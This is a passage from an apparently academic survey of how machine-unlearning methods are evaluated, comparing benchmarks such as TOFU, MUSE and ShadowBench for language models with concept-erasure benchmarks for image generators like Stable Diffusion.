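Retraining a large language model to serve as a reference costs too much, and nobody knows every document that mentions a given person. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on 20 questions and answers about each author. The facts appear nowhere else, so they could make a reference just by repeating the fine-tuning without the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set.

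GPT-4's first attempts were too similar. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often used words such as "shadows" and "tides". Such patterns could let a model guess facts it had never learned, so the team fixed each author's birthplace, genre and other details in advance.

A model may stop giving the correct answer and still find it more likely than a wrong one. The truth ratio can reveal this. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the correct answer is historical fiction. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording used in training, so the test uses a paraphrase of the correct answer. It compares this with five wrong answers in the same form, such as "romance":

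$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde{a}$ is the paraphrased correct answer and the $\hat{a}_i$ are the wrong answers. The exponents adjust for length, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer.

Suppose the wrong answers average 0.10 after this adjustment and the correct one has 0.40. The truth ratio is then 0.25, so the model favours the correct answer. If unlearning lowers the correct answer to 0.10, the ratio is 1 and the preference is gone. If it lowers the correct answer to 0.02, the ratio is 5. That would also reveal that the model had been trained on information about Montenegro, because a model without that training would not be expected to rate the correct answer below the wrong ones.

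Even the reference will favour the truth on some questions by luck, so TOFU compares the whole distribution of truth ratios on the forget set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test takes the share of questions on which each model's truth ratio is at or below that value, and $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares. With $n$ questions for each model, the formulas in the TOFU paper give a p-value of

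$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Forget quality is this p-value. A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the altered model and the reference.

A forget set of two authors has 40 questions. If the truth ratio is at most 0.5 on 24 of them for the altered model and on 8 for the reference, and the gap is no larger at any other value, then $D = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ and $p$ is about 0.003, so the altered model fails at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 16 questions instead of 24, $D$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.40, so the model passes. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the same gap of 0.2 gives a $p$ of about 0.0000002, and the model fails. A good score on a small forget set may therefore only mean that the set had too few questions to detect a difference.

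The measure works in clear cases. When Maini and colleagues compared reference models trained without data on the authors to be forgotten, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. When they compared a reference model with a model trained on data about all the authors, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

None of the four simple unlearning methods tested worked well. On the two-author forget set, the Llama models never scored above 0.01 for forget quality. On larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality but were unusable. One answered a question about an author's future with a phrase that ended in "running running running". A model that produces gibberish may assign equally low probability to correct and wrong answers, so it can match the reference on the truth ratio.

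For this reason TOFU has a second score, model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine results: probability, word overlap and truth ratio, each measured on the remaining invented authors (the retain set), on real authors and on general facts. The separate results are more informative than the mean. In one experiment, the team trained Llama to forget ten invented authors while also training it normally on the retain set. Its answers about the retained authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and those about general facts hardly changed.

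Later work has questioned and altered these measures. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality depends heavily on whether the test uses the original answers or paraphrases. *Replay What Matters* (2026) keeps forget quality but uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.30 and four have 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.10 and the geometric mean is 0.07, so the truth ratio falls by more than a quarter for the same model. Within one paper, the change also applies to the reference model, but scores from papers with different formulas are hard to compare.

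### The six criteria of MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) based *MUSE* on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one model on the forget and retain sets together and a reference model on the retain set alone. They then tested eight unlearning methods on six criteria, three that matter to the data owner and three that matter to the company running the model.

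For verbatim memorisation, the model receives the opening of a passage and the test measures how much its continuation overlaps with the original. For knowledge memorisation, it answers questions about the text, and the test measures the overlap with the correct answers. Privacy leakage concerns whether an outsider could tell that the text had been in the training data. A membership inference attack tries to separate the forget set from similar texts that the model never saw, using the probabilities the model gives them. AUC measures how well the attack does, and 0.5 is chance. The leakage score is

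$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A large negative score means that the text is still unusually likely under the model. A large positive score means that unlearning has made the text abnormally unlikely, which also reveals that the model was trained on it.

Utility is the model's score on questions about the retain set. The last two criteria are scalability, which is how results change as the forget set grows, and sustainability, which is how they change over successive removal requests.

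The table gives results for the news articles in per cent. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget set without moving the model too far from the original. Gradient ascent and task vectors work much as they do in image generators.

| Model | Verbatim text | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
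| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

The reference model scores 20.8 on verbatim text even though it was not trained on the articles, because any two news texts share some words. A score of zero is therefore too low, and the models that scored zero here could no longer answer questions about retained articles either. The model in the fifth row shows why MUSE tests verbatim text and knowledge separately. It could hardly reproduce the articles but still answered questions about them far better than the reference model did.

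Lee and colleagues conclude that only one method avoided severe privacy leakage. This appears to be gradient ascent on the news articles, but it left the model with no utility, and its leakage on the Harry Potter books was −25.0. They also write that every method reduced utility by at least 24%, but their table shows no loss with task vectors on news, because task vectors left the model almost unchanged.

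To test scalability, the team enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and utility was lowest at the largest size. To test sustainability, they split the larger set into four requests and carried them out one after another, and utility tended to fall with each request. Both experiments measured only utility, so they can't show whether articles from the first request had come back by the fourth, as deleted pictures sometimes did in the image generators Kim and colleagues tested.

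### Criticism of the benchmarks

By the end of 2024, a few benchmarks were influential. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% used a forget set and a retain set. Thirty-one percent used TOFU or WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Four of the papers relied on WMDP alone, although its developers had warned against this.

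Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the test questions of popular benchmarks. They kept to coherent English questions on each benchmark's own topic and excluded attack tools such as optimised strings or access to the weights. Some of the changed questions still brought back supposedly forgotten information, and others revealed much more damage to retained knowledge than the original benchmark had shown.

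Existing benchmarks test forgotten and retained material in separate questions, but a user might ask about a forgotten author and a remembered one in the same sentence. The most harmful changes to the benchmark questions combined the two, and methods that did well on separate questions could then fail badly.

Their second objection is that benchmarks encourage developers to fit their methods to the test. WMDP doesn't specify which training data to remove, so its questions in effect define the target. A developer who studies those questions can build a method that blocks them and little else.

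Thaker and colleagues accept that all tests of language models are sensitive to wording, but give two reasons why this matters more in tests of unlearning. An unstable score on a general test leaves some uncertainty about a model's ability, whereas in unlearning it can mean that private information is exposed. They also found that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to changes in wording than it was before.

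### Testing the measures themselves

Other research examines which measures of forgetting are trustworthy. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which shares three authors with TOFU, combines nine unlearning methods and 16 evaluations from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one software framework. It also provides more than 450 saved models and a procedure for testing the measures. A faithful measure distinguishes models that have the knowledge from those that don't. A robust measure remains reliable when someone trains the model on the forgotten material again or compresses its weights.

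*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the basis of forget quality, was the most faithful of the 13 but less robust than the truth ratio. BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap, had the best combined score. That result comes from one old model, and fixed questions with short expected answers may suit word overlap better than free conversation would.

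This work helps researchers choose among existing measures. It addresses the objection about benchmark questions less directly, because even a faithful measure will miss knowledge those questions don't cover.

### ShadowBench: asking without the name

Most tests of whether a model has forgotten someone use that person's name in the question. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) addresses this gap by giving a description instead, and the model has to pick which of four statements is about the same person. For example, the question may describe the founder of Blue Origin, and the correct option a former chief executive of Amazon. To answer, the model would normally have to recognise Jeff Bezos from the first description and connect him with the second.

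The people come from technology, tennis and acting. The popular ones rank in the top 10% of their field by a score based on Wikipedia page views, references and article length, and the obscure ones rank in the bottom 10%. In the first two versions of the test, models used shortcuts such as eliminating options by gender or era. In the final version, all four options describe people of the same gender who were active within 25 years of one another.

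Questions without names are harder even before any unlearning. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 77.6% of questions about obscure actors when the question included the actor's name and 56.9% when it didn't. So for the unlearning tests, Maharjan and Liu kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying the person.

Their main experiment tried to make Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B forget Elon Musk. Besides accuracy, they measured a leakage rate, the share of questions for which the model names the erased person in its written reasoning. After NPO, Qwen still answered 64.9% of the questions correctly and named Musk in its reasoning on 92.2%. Llama named him far less often, but its accuracy on questions about other people fell to between 37% and 52%, depending on the method.

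The team then tested Qwen with NPO on people from all three fields. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Field | Popular: accuracy | Popular: leakage | Obscure: accuracy | Obscure: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Tennis | 79.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Acting | 36.6 | 76.7 | 62.5 | 0.0 |

For popular people, the model reconstructed the name in at least 74% of cases. For obscure people it never did, yet it still chose the right option 60% to 90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model connects facts about obscure people without using the name. They consider this the greater risk to privacy, because a name filter would miss it.

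The evidence is stronger for popular people. A model that had never read about Musk could not name him, so a name in the reasoning is clear evidence of remaining knowledge. A correct choice among four statements could come from a guess or from matching the topic of the question to the answer. ShadowBench has no reference model retrained without the forgotten data to show how often that happens. The percentages for obscure people also suggest very few questions, since 62.5% could be five out of eight.

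It is also less clear that all the methods had first passed a normal test. With gradient ascent, Qwen's word-overlap score on direct questions about Musk fell only from 0.311 to 0.272. NPO lowered it to 0.112, but the score for people whose information the model was supposed to retain fell almost as far, from 0.272 to 0.102. The usual test would therefore have shown a problem with the NPO model, but not that it still retained so much information about Musk.

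### Silence in the output and change inside the model

ShadowBench tests the model's written reasoning, but a model may keep knowledge that it doesn't write down. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) combines two measures to find such cases. One is the share of answers that contain the erased person's name. The other, EL10, is the total probability that the model gives to up to ten words associated with the person during the first ten steps of an answer, divided by the same total from before unlearning.

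If the name appears in at most 5% of answers and EL10 is below 1, they count the result as real weakening of the knowledge. If the name is rare but EL10 is above 1, they call it obfuscation. The table gives some of their results, including several for their own method, ERUF, which finds a pattern of internal activity typical of the person and trains the model to suppress it.

| Method and model | Answers with the name (%) | EL10 |
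|---|---|---|
| ERUF, Llama 8B | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| ERUF, Llama 3B | 0.0 | 3.06 |
| ERUF, Qwen 8B | 3.3 | 11.03 |
| ERUF, Qwen 14B | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| ReGLU, Llama 8B | 1.5 | 13.13 |
| SimNPO, Llama 8B | 72.7 | 0.82 |

The two Qwen models look similar when only names are counted, but their EL10 values differ by a factor of about 300. The difference seems to matter in practice. Attempts to recover erased people from Llama 8B with aliases, descriptions, translations and similar prompts succeeded 64% of the time on the original model, 72% after ReGLU and 20% after ERUF.

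EL10 could miss knowledge deeper in the network because it uses next-word probabilities, which are still outputs even if the reader never sees them. Mahmood and colleagues found that ERUF changed internal activity about 5.9 times as much on prompts about erased people as on ordinary prompts, but a change in activity doesn't prove that the information is gone. They call EL10 a proxy and don't claim irreversible deletion.

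The comparison may also favour ERUF, because its training directly lowers the probability of the person's name, and EL10 counts parts of the name when there are too few other suitable words. ReGLU's place among the obfuscating methods is also uncertain, because in another table in the paper it names the erased person in 10.6% of answers, above the 5% limit.

### Which failures the tests detect

These tests are good at detecting knowledge that a model reveals when asked directly, and TOFU's reference helps distinguish that knowledge from a lucky guess. ShadowBench can detect knowledge that resurfaces when the model is given a description, and EL10 can detect words that the model is close to producing. TOFU and MUSE also reliably detect when a model has stopped working.

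These studies are much weaker on what happens after unlearning. None of them examined ordinary later training on something else, which is a milder test than training the model on the forgotten material again. Mahmood and colleagues erased five people and then another five, and the first five names stayed out of the answers. But after the first step, the probability of words associated with the first five had risen by about two thirds, which their own rule would count as obfuscation. It fell below the original level only after the second step.

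The tests also give little detail about damage to other knowledge. Most report an average over the retain set, which would hardly change if a few subjects were badly damaged. Questions that combine forgotten and retained material are still rare. Mahmood and colleagues found that erasing one musician with ERUF can suppress knowledge of others, but scores on six of their eight general ability tests changed by about half a point or less.

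## How tests for images and for text differ

Suppose the actor Tom Cruise asks a company to make its models forget him. The company has a language model that can answer questions about his life and an image generator that can draw his face. The table shows how researchers would usually test each model afterwards.

| | Language model | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Listed facts or documents about him | His likeness, identified by his name |
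| Standard of success | Match with a retrained reference, if one exists; otherwise wrong or missing answers | Few or no recognisable images of him |
| Reading the output | Token probabilities, word overlap, mentions of his name | A face-recognition model |
| Randomness | Often avoided by scoring a fixed answer | Many images from different seeds |
| Damage elsewhere | Wrong answers about other people, loss of fluency | Other faces missing or distorted, attributes in the wrong place |

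Some of these differences follow from the medium, but others are habits of two separate research communities.

### A list of facts and a face in many photographs

A tester can list what the language model should no longer know about Cruise, such as his birthplace and the films he starred in, and turn each item into a question with a known answer. The list is never complete, but it defines what the test covers.

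When an image generator is meant to forget a famous man, the target is usually specified only by his name. The photographs from which the model learned his face are scattered through its training data. Some captions name him, others mention only a film or an event, and he may be in the background of someone else's picture, so nobody has an exact record of what the model should forget. It is unclear, for instance, whether the model should still draw a wax figure of him or a professional lookalike.

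Some generators take a face as input instead of a name. *PIU* (2026) deals with Arc2Face, which generates images of a person from a numerical description of their face. A method that redirects the words "Tom Cruise" would have no effect on such a model.

### Untraining and unlearning

Cruise might want the company to remove the effect of particular photographs, or to make the model unable to draw him at all. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for both aims. They call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour.

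Let $D$ be the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure, $S$ the examples to be removed, and $S^{\text{full}}$ all examples in $D$ of the same concept. Untraining should produce a model that behaves like $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, which is trained without the examples in $S$, while unlearning should produce one that behaves like $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, which is trained without any example of the concept.

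If the training data contain 5,000 photographs of Cruise and he lists 50 of them, a model trained without those 50 would still have 4,950 and would draw him almost as well as before. Correct untraining would change very little, unless the model had memorised one of the 50 closely enough to reproduce it. Unlearning, however, has to generalise from the 50 to all the others. The two aims coincide only if the company finds every photograph.

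TOFU measures untraining and unlearning at once, because its fictional authors appear only in the questions and answers that researchers remove. MUSE is closer to a test of untraining. Its retrained reference model scored 33.1% on questions about the forgotten news, so a similar score counts as successful untraining, but a model meant to know nothing about the events would need a lower score. Tests on real people, such as ShadowBench, measure unlearning.

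Image benchmarks also test unlearning, but only part of it. Triantafillou and colleagues treat concept erasure in image generators as a related problem with its own criteria, because researchers judge it by the images the model generates and don't require the altered model to match a retrained one.

A test designed for untraining can give the wrong answer about unlearning, or vice versa. For example, a membership inference attack might find no trace of the 50 photographs of Cruise in a model that still draws him perfectly. That would be evidence of successful untraining, but not of successful unlearning.

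Researchers who study image generators distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues object that it is unclear whether these terms describe the input to a method or its result. For example, a developer can supply a few photographs and remove a single picture, a whole person or nothing from the model.

### What a retrained reference allows

Without a reference, testers have to assume what a perfect result looks like. For images, they usually assume the target should never appear and everything else should stay as it was. Both assumptions can be wrong. A model that had never seen Tom Cruise might still draw a dark-haired man who resembles him, and photographs of Cruise may have helped the original model learn the faces of his co-stars.

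Triantafillou and colleagues use an existing measure, cross-influence, that captures this second effect. For a classifier $f$, the cross-influence of training example $i$ on another example $j$ is

$$\Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

where $x_j$ is the example and $y_j$ its correct label. It is the drop in the chance of a correct prediction for $j$ when $i$ is left out of training.

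Comparing the altered generator with one retrained without Cruise would also give a fairer baseline for interference. Suppose the original generator draws a recognisable co-star in 90% of images, the altered one in 60%, and the retrained one in 85%. Five of the 30 lost points then come from the missing photographs and 25 from the erasure method. EraseBench, HUB and I-CARE compare altered models with the original, so they would count all 30 as damage.

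A retrained reference is rarely available for a large image model. Retraining Stable Diffusion without Cruise would be expensive, and someone would first have to find every photograph of him, including those whose captions don't mention him. Removing those photographs would still not be enough, because the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may also have learned to connect his name with his appearance, and OpenAI trained that encoder separately on data it has not released.

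Large language models have much the same problem. TOFU avoids it by using invented authors, but ShadowBench tests real people and has no reference. The contrast in the table is therefore partly between invented and real targets.

### Comparing models internally

After unlearning, a model can match a retrained one in its outputs but still differ internally. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) removed one class of pictures from image classifiers and compared the results with ten models retrained without that class. Its main experiments use only classifiers, which label pictures, so they are indirect evidence about image generators and language models.

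The comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models represent the same pictures internally. In the most detailed experiment, five of seven unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, as retraining did. On pictures from that class, the retrained models averaged about 0.80 similarity with one another, while the unlearned models scored between 0.02 and 0.63 against them. The original model scored 0.58 before unlearning, and four of the seven methods lowered that score.

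The ten references also show how much retrained models differ by chance. Most pairs had a similarity between 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten class. With a single reference, a tester could mistake part of this normal variation for a failure to forget.

Yong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal values to test whether it could still identify the forgotten class. It recognised 98.2% of those pictures with the original model and 45.1% with one retrained without the class. Even a model that never trained on the class develops features that help to identify it, so zero recognition is the wrong standard for unlearning.

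The two internal measures can rank methods differently, so the result of an internal comparison also depends on which measure is used. The SCRUB method scored 46.0% on the simple classifier, within a percentage point of the retrained model, but its CKA was only 0.52. POUR-P had one of the highest CKA scores, 0.63, yet the classifier still recognised 83.4% of the forgotten pictures.

Some of these differences affected how easily the models relearned the forgotten class. When the team trained the models on five forgotten pictures, the model unlearned with SSD recovered the class after 25 to 35 passes through the training data, while the retrained models that recovered it needed 44 to 48. But a large internal difference doesn't always make relearning easy. The model unlearned with Amnesiac had a CKA of only 0.09 and didn't recover the class in any of three attempts.

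A short argument shows how outputs can hide a difference. A classifier's last layer multiplies its internal values $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a few scores. If $z$ is a vector for which $Wz = 0$, then

$$W(h + z) = Wh$$

so adding $z$ changes the inside of the model and none of its outputs. The last layer of Stable Diffusion's U-Net also compresses its input, so it can hide differences in the same way. A language model usually does the opposite at this point and turns a few thousand internal values into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. A difference just before the last layer would therefore normally affect some token probabilities, although differences in earlier layers could still stay hidden.

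### Reading an answer and recognising a face

A program can check whether a text contains the words "Tom Cruise", and it can read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. Both checks require the tester to know what to look for. A search for the name may miss a paraphrase or a description that identifies Cruise without naming him. Testers often need a second language model to judge longer answers, and it can make mistakes, much as an image detector can.

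When the output is an image, a person or a detector such as HUB's always has to recognise the face. Resemblance is also a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how close a generated face must be to count as Cruise. Sarwar and colleagues report that a classifier's confidence that an image shows an erased concept can fall sharply while the CLIP similarity between the image and the concept's name falls only slightly. They recommend reporting both measures, since a classifier may no longer label a face as Cruise even when the CLIP similarity indicates that much of the resemblance remains.

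Rare outputs are also easier to detect in a language model than in an image generator. If the language model gives Cruise's birthplace a 0.2% probability as the next word, a tester can find that probability with one calculation. If the image generator has a 0.2% chance of drawing him, a tester needs about 1,500 images for a 95% chance of seeing him even once. Calculating that rate directly is impractical because it requires summing the probabilities of every possible image that looks like him.

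Testing a language model with an open question also requires sampling. Researchers can easily calculate the probability of one fixed answer, but they have to estimate from samples how likely the model is to reveal a person's birthplace in any wording. Language tests seem less random than image tests partly because researchers so often score a fixed answer.

### Damage that only a picture can show

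A language model can reply that it doesn't know who Cruise is, but an image generator must fill the whole picture. If the prompt asks for Cruise in a blue jacket shaking hands with a woman in a red dress, the altered model has to draw something in his place. It may draw a stranger, which is probably the best result. It may also draw the woman twice, merge the two hands or turn her dress blue.

Some image failures, such as distorted bodies and wrongly coloured objects, have no direct counterpart in text. The nearest equivalent to the blue dress would be a language model that credits Cruise's films to another actor. TOFU and MUSE would record this as a wrong answer without showing that the fact had moved from one person to another. Gibberish roughly corresponds to a blurred picture, but a sharp, attractive picture can still show someone with six fingers. An image test therefore has to examine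 the rest of the scene even when the target is gone.

### Retrained references for image generators

When an image generator must unlearn a known set of pictures, retraining without them can serve as the standard. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) call retraining the "concrete gold standard" for this task, called untraining above. Kim and colleagues later tested the paper's method, SISS, on long sequences of deletions.

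Suppose that a developer wants to remove $k$ pictures, the set $A$, from a training set $X$ of $n$ pictures. Let $L$ be the average denoising loss over a set. The loss for training on the remaining pictures can then be written as

$$L_{X \setminus A} = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_X - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A$$

The second term pushes the model away from the deleted pictures. When one face out of 30,000 is deleted, this term has a weight of only 1/29,999, so continuing to train on the other faces removes that face very slowly. SISS multiplies the term by $1+s$, with $s > 0$. This speeds up forgetting, but the model minimises a different loss from the one used in retraining, so it can overshoot the retrained reference.

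Alberti and colleagues tested unlearning by deleting six celebrity faces, one at a time, from an image generator that takes no prompt. They measured how closely the model could recover each photograph from a noisy copy. The similarity was 0.87 before deletion, and the unlearning method SISS reduced it to 0.36 without worsening FID. Continued training on the other faces left the similarity at 0.87.

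The results for faces include no retrained model, so SISS may not have succeeded as clearly as it appears to. The noisy photograph still shows much of the face, so a model that had never trained on the photograph might also reconstruct it fairly well. If so, 0.36 would be lower than the standard requires. The team also calculated the photograph's exact likelihood, which is the closest thing in these tests to a token probability. SISS lowered that likelihood, but only a retrained model could show how low it should be.

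Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, did train reference models. Their method uses an ordinary multi-step generator to train a faster one that draws an image in a single step and leaves out chosen data. For comparison, they trained a multi-step generator on only the retained pictures, then used it to train a single-step one. Retraining was feasible because these models are small and draw handwritten digits or the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10.

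In one experiment, Leonov and colleagues removed all automobiles and trucks from a CIFAR-10 diffusion model. FID on the retained classes was 3.15, close to the 2.82 of the retrained single-step generator. A classifier labelled 1.11% of the new model's images as automobiles and 1.25% as trucks. They did not report these two rates for the retrained models, so it is unclear how many of these images actually show vehicles and how many the classifier mislabelled.

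A retrained model can also be a poor reference. On handwritten digits, one version of an unlearning method had a better FID than the retrained single-step generator (3.57 against 5.72). Its developers warn that the retrained baseline was sensitive in this case, so the result is weak evidence that the method beats retraining.

These experiments show that a retrained reference is possible for image models if the model is small enough to retrain and the list of what to remove is complete. Because Leonov and colleagues removed every picture in a class, their experiment tests untraining and unlearning at the same time, as TOFU does.

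Such methods are harder to apply to large models. *Finding DoRI* (2025) used SISS on 112 images memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4, but nine remained in the model because the data SISS needs were not available. A person who wants to be removed from the model entirely would have this problem with every missing photograph.

### Related knowledge in language models

Unlearning can damage related knowledge in text models as well as image models, as the results of TOFU and of Mahmood and colleagues showed. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a "ripple effect" that other researchers observed in language models. A model trained to forget the steps for theft may also forget how to make a bomb, even though the forget set does not mention bombs.

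Triantafillou and colleagues regard this as a possible success, because the model may have lost its broader tendency to give harmful answers. If the developer wanted to remove only the instructions for theft, the same result would count as over-erasure. There is a similar disagreement about whether erasing "food" should remove pizza.

The target can also survive unlearning similarly in text and images. After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, a language model may stop producing the exact answer used in unlearning, while some of that answer's probability moves to paraphrases. SEE found a comparable failure in an image model that no longer drew "a bird" but still drew "a red bird".

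Image researchers have examined damage to related concepts in more detail, but a similar study is possible for text. A tester could ask the altered language model about each of Cruise's co-stars and directors and report the results for each person instead of an average.

### Medium or habit

Sarwar and colleagues define successful unlearning as matching a retrained model, for text, images, audio and video. But the measures they list for a forgotten person have fixed targets. Face recognition should fall to chance, and correct mentions of the name should approach zero. A retrained model would not necessarily reach either level for a real person, so there is a gap between the formal standard and everyday practice for both images and text.

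Vision-language models take images as input but answer in text, so they help show whether image and text tests differ because of the medium or because of researchers' habits. Their benchmarks for identity resemble TOFU more than HUB. According to the survey, CLEAR uses 200 invented people with 3,700 images, and FIUBench uses 400 invented people. MLLMU-Bench combines 500 invented people with 153 celebrities. The survey's main benchmarks for diffusion models instead use real styles, portraits and other existing concepts.

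The choice between invented and real people therefore doesn't depend on whether a model handles text or images. Researchers could fine-tune an image generator on captioned pictures of invented people, then fine-tune a second copy with some of those people left out. The second copy would serve as a reference, and making it would take only fine-tuning. This test would probably be easier than a real request, because each invented person would appear in only a few neatly captioned pictures, while Cruise's face is spread across a huge collection that nobody has fully labelled. TOFU has the same weakness.

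Testing an image generator requires judging resemblance and inspecting whole scenes because its output is images. A vision-language benchmark avoids most of this by asking questions with text answers, so its methods can inform tests of an image generator but can't replace examining the pictures.

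## What a systematic analysis would need to cover

Researchers have measured most kinds of failure after erasure at least once, but in separate studies with different targets, prompts and detectors. The table compares six of these studies. SD stands for Stable Diffusion, and a dash means the study's main tests did not cover that failure.

| | EraseBench | SEE | HUB | I-CARE | Komaei Koma and colleagues | Suriyakumar and colleagues |
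|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SD 1.4 | SD 1.4; some tests on 1.5 and 2.1 | SD 1.5 | SD 1.4 | SD 1.4; some tests on SD 3 and FLUX | SD 1.4 and 2.1 |
| Methods | ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler, AdvUnlearn | ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, RECE, SPM | ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler, Concept Ablation, Selective Amnesia, Safe Latent Diffusion | UCE, SPARE, MUNBa | ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler, SalUn, ACE, EAP, SAFREE, Forget-Me-Not | ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, SDD, EraseDiff, SHS |
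| Target still appears on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target appears with other wording | Paraphrases | Variants and category members | Translations and attacks | – | – | – |
| Damage to close relatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Styles only | – |
| Damage to distant concepts | Two subjects | Yes | COCO averages | Within each list | – | – |
| Loss of the rest of the prompt | Partly | Misplaced attributes | Missing objects | – | – | – |
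| Prompts that fail only with some seeds | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Return after later training | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Return after later erasures | – | Variants of one object | – | – | – | – |
| Differences between runs of the same erasure | – | – | Unclear | – | – | – |

UCE is the only method in all six studies, and ESD and MACE are in five. But the teams erased different targets, so the results for UCE come from different altered models. In EraseBench, most of the sheep disappeared after UCE erased "goat". Nobody has checked whether that model also puts the goat's colour on other things, or whether the goat comes back after fine-tuning.

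The last three rows are nearly empty. Suriyakumar and colleagues mainly studied whether fine-tuning brings back the target, but it might also repair or further damage the concepts that the erasure harmed. SEE's gradual erasure removed variants of one object, and Kim and colleagues deleted single pictures, so neither experiment shows whether erasing Monet can bring back a previously erased Mickey Mouse. Benitez Pereira and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to adding sequences of erasures to I-CARE, but they leave this to future work and note that it would take a lot of compute.

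All six studies also rely on text prompts. Users can instead give a generator an embedding learned from a few pictures or starting noise recovered from an existing picture. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests erasure with both.

To fill these gaps, an analysis would need:

- a written boundary for the target, including its synonyms, variants and members
- a choice of retained concepts that doesn't assume which ones will suffer
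- compound prompts, both with and without the target
- enough seeds to find prompts that fail only sometimes
- further tests after ordinary fine-tuning and after later erasures
- a comparison of methods at equal forgetting
- at least one recent architecture and one model that draws in a few steps
- several independent runs of each erasure

### The boundary, the retained concepts and the prompts

SEE's results for "food" and "outdoor" are hard to interpret because nobody had stated what the erasure should cover. A team could avoid this problem by making three lists before erasing anything: concepts that should disappear, concepts that should stay, and concepts that reasonable developers would disagree about. It could then report results for the disputed concepts separately.

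The choice of boundary can change a score considerably. In HUB's pinpoint-ness test for unsafe content, the original model drew 60.9% of the 100 related words correctly. If ten of those words were synonyms of the target and the model drew them correctly as often as the others, a perfect erasure would lower the score to about 55%. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 54.1%, so nearly all of its apparent damage could be intended.

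Any rule for choosing which retained concepts to test can miss some of the damage. EraseBench relied largely on a language model to identify similar concepts, and HUB relied on CLIP. I-CARE tests every pair on a list, but each list contains only people, only dog breeds or only scenes, so it can't show whether erasing a politician harms images of a dog breed. A safer choice would combine closely related concepts with a random sample from a broad vocabulary. Erasing "French horn" with ESD damaged several unrelated classes, which is a good reason to include the random sample.

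A systematic analysis would also need enough images of each concept to tell a real loss from chance. HUB (Moon et al.) generated ten images per related word. After Receler erased Pikachu, the character Stitch went from appearing in seven images to none, which is a clear loss. After MACE erased Pikachu, Stitch appeared in five, a drop that could easily be chance with so few images.

More specialised detectors could reveal smaller changes. Benitez Pereira and colleagues suggest that when a method replaces a dog breed with a cat, a cat classifier might detect that other breeds have become slightly more catlike. They also suggest starting with simple subjects such as geometric shapes, where it would be easier to isolate the mechanism.

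Tests of compound prompts should include the same retained object in several settings. After erasing "couch", a tester could ask for a plant, then a blue vase and a plant, then a blue couch and a plant. If the plant turns blue only in the last case, the missing couch is the likely reason. If it also turns blue beside the vase, the erasure has probably harmed the model's general ability to assign colours.

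### Ten thousand prompts or one

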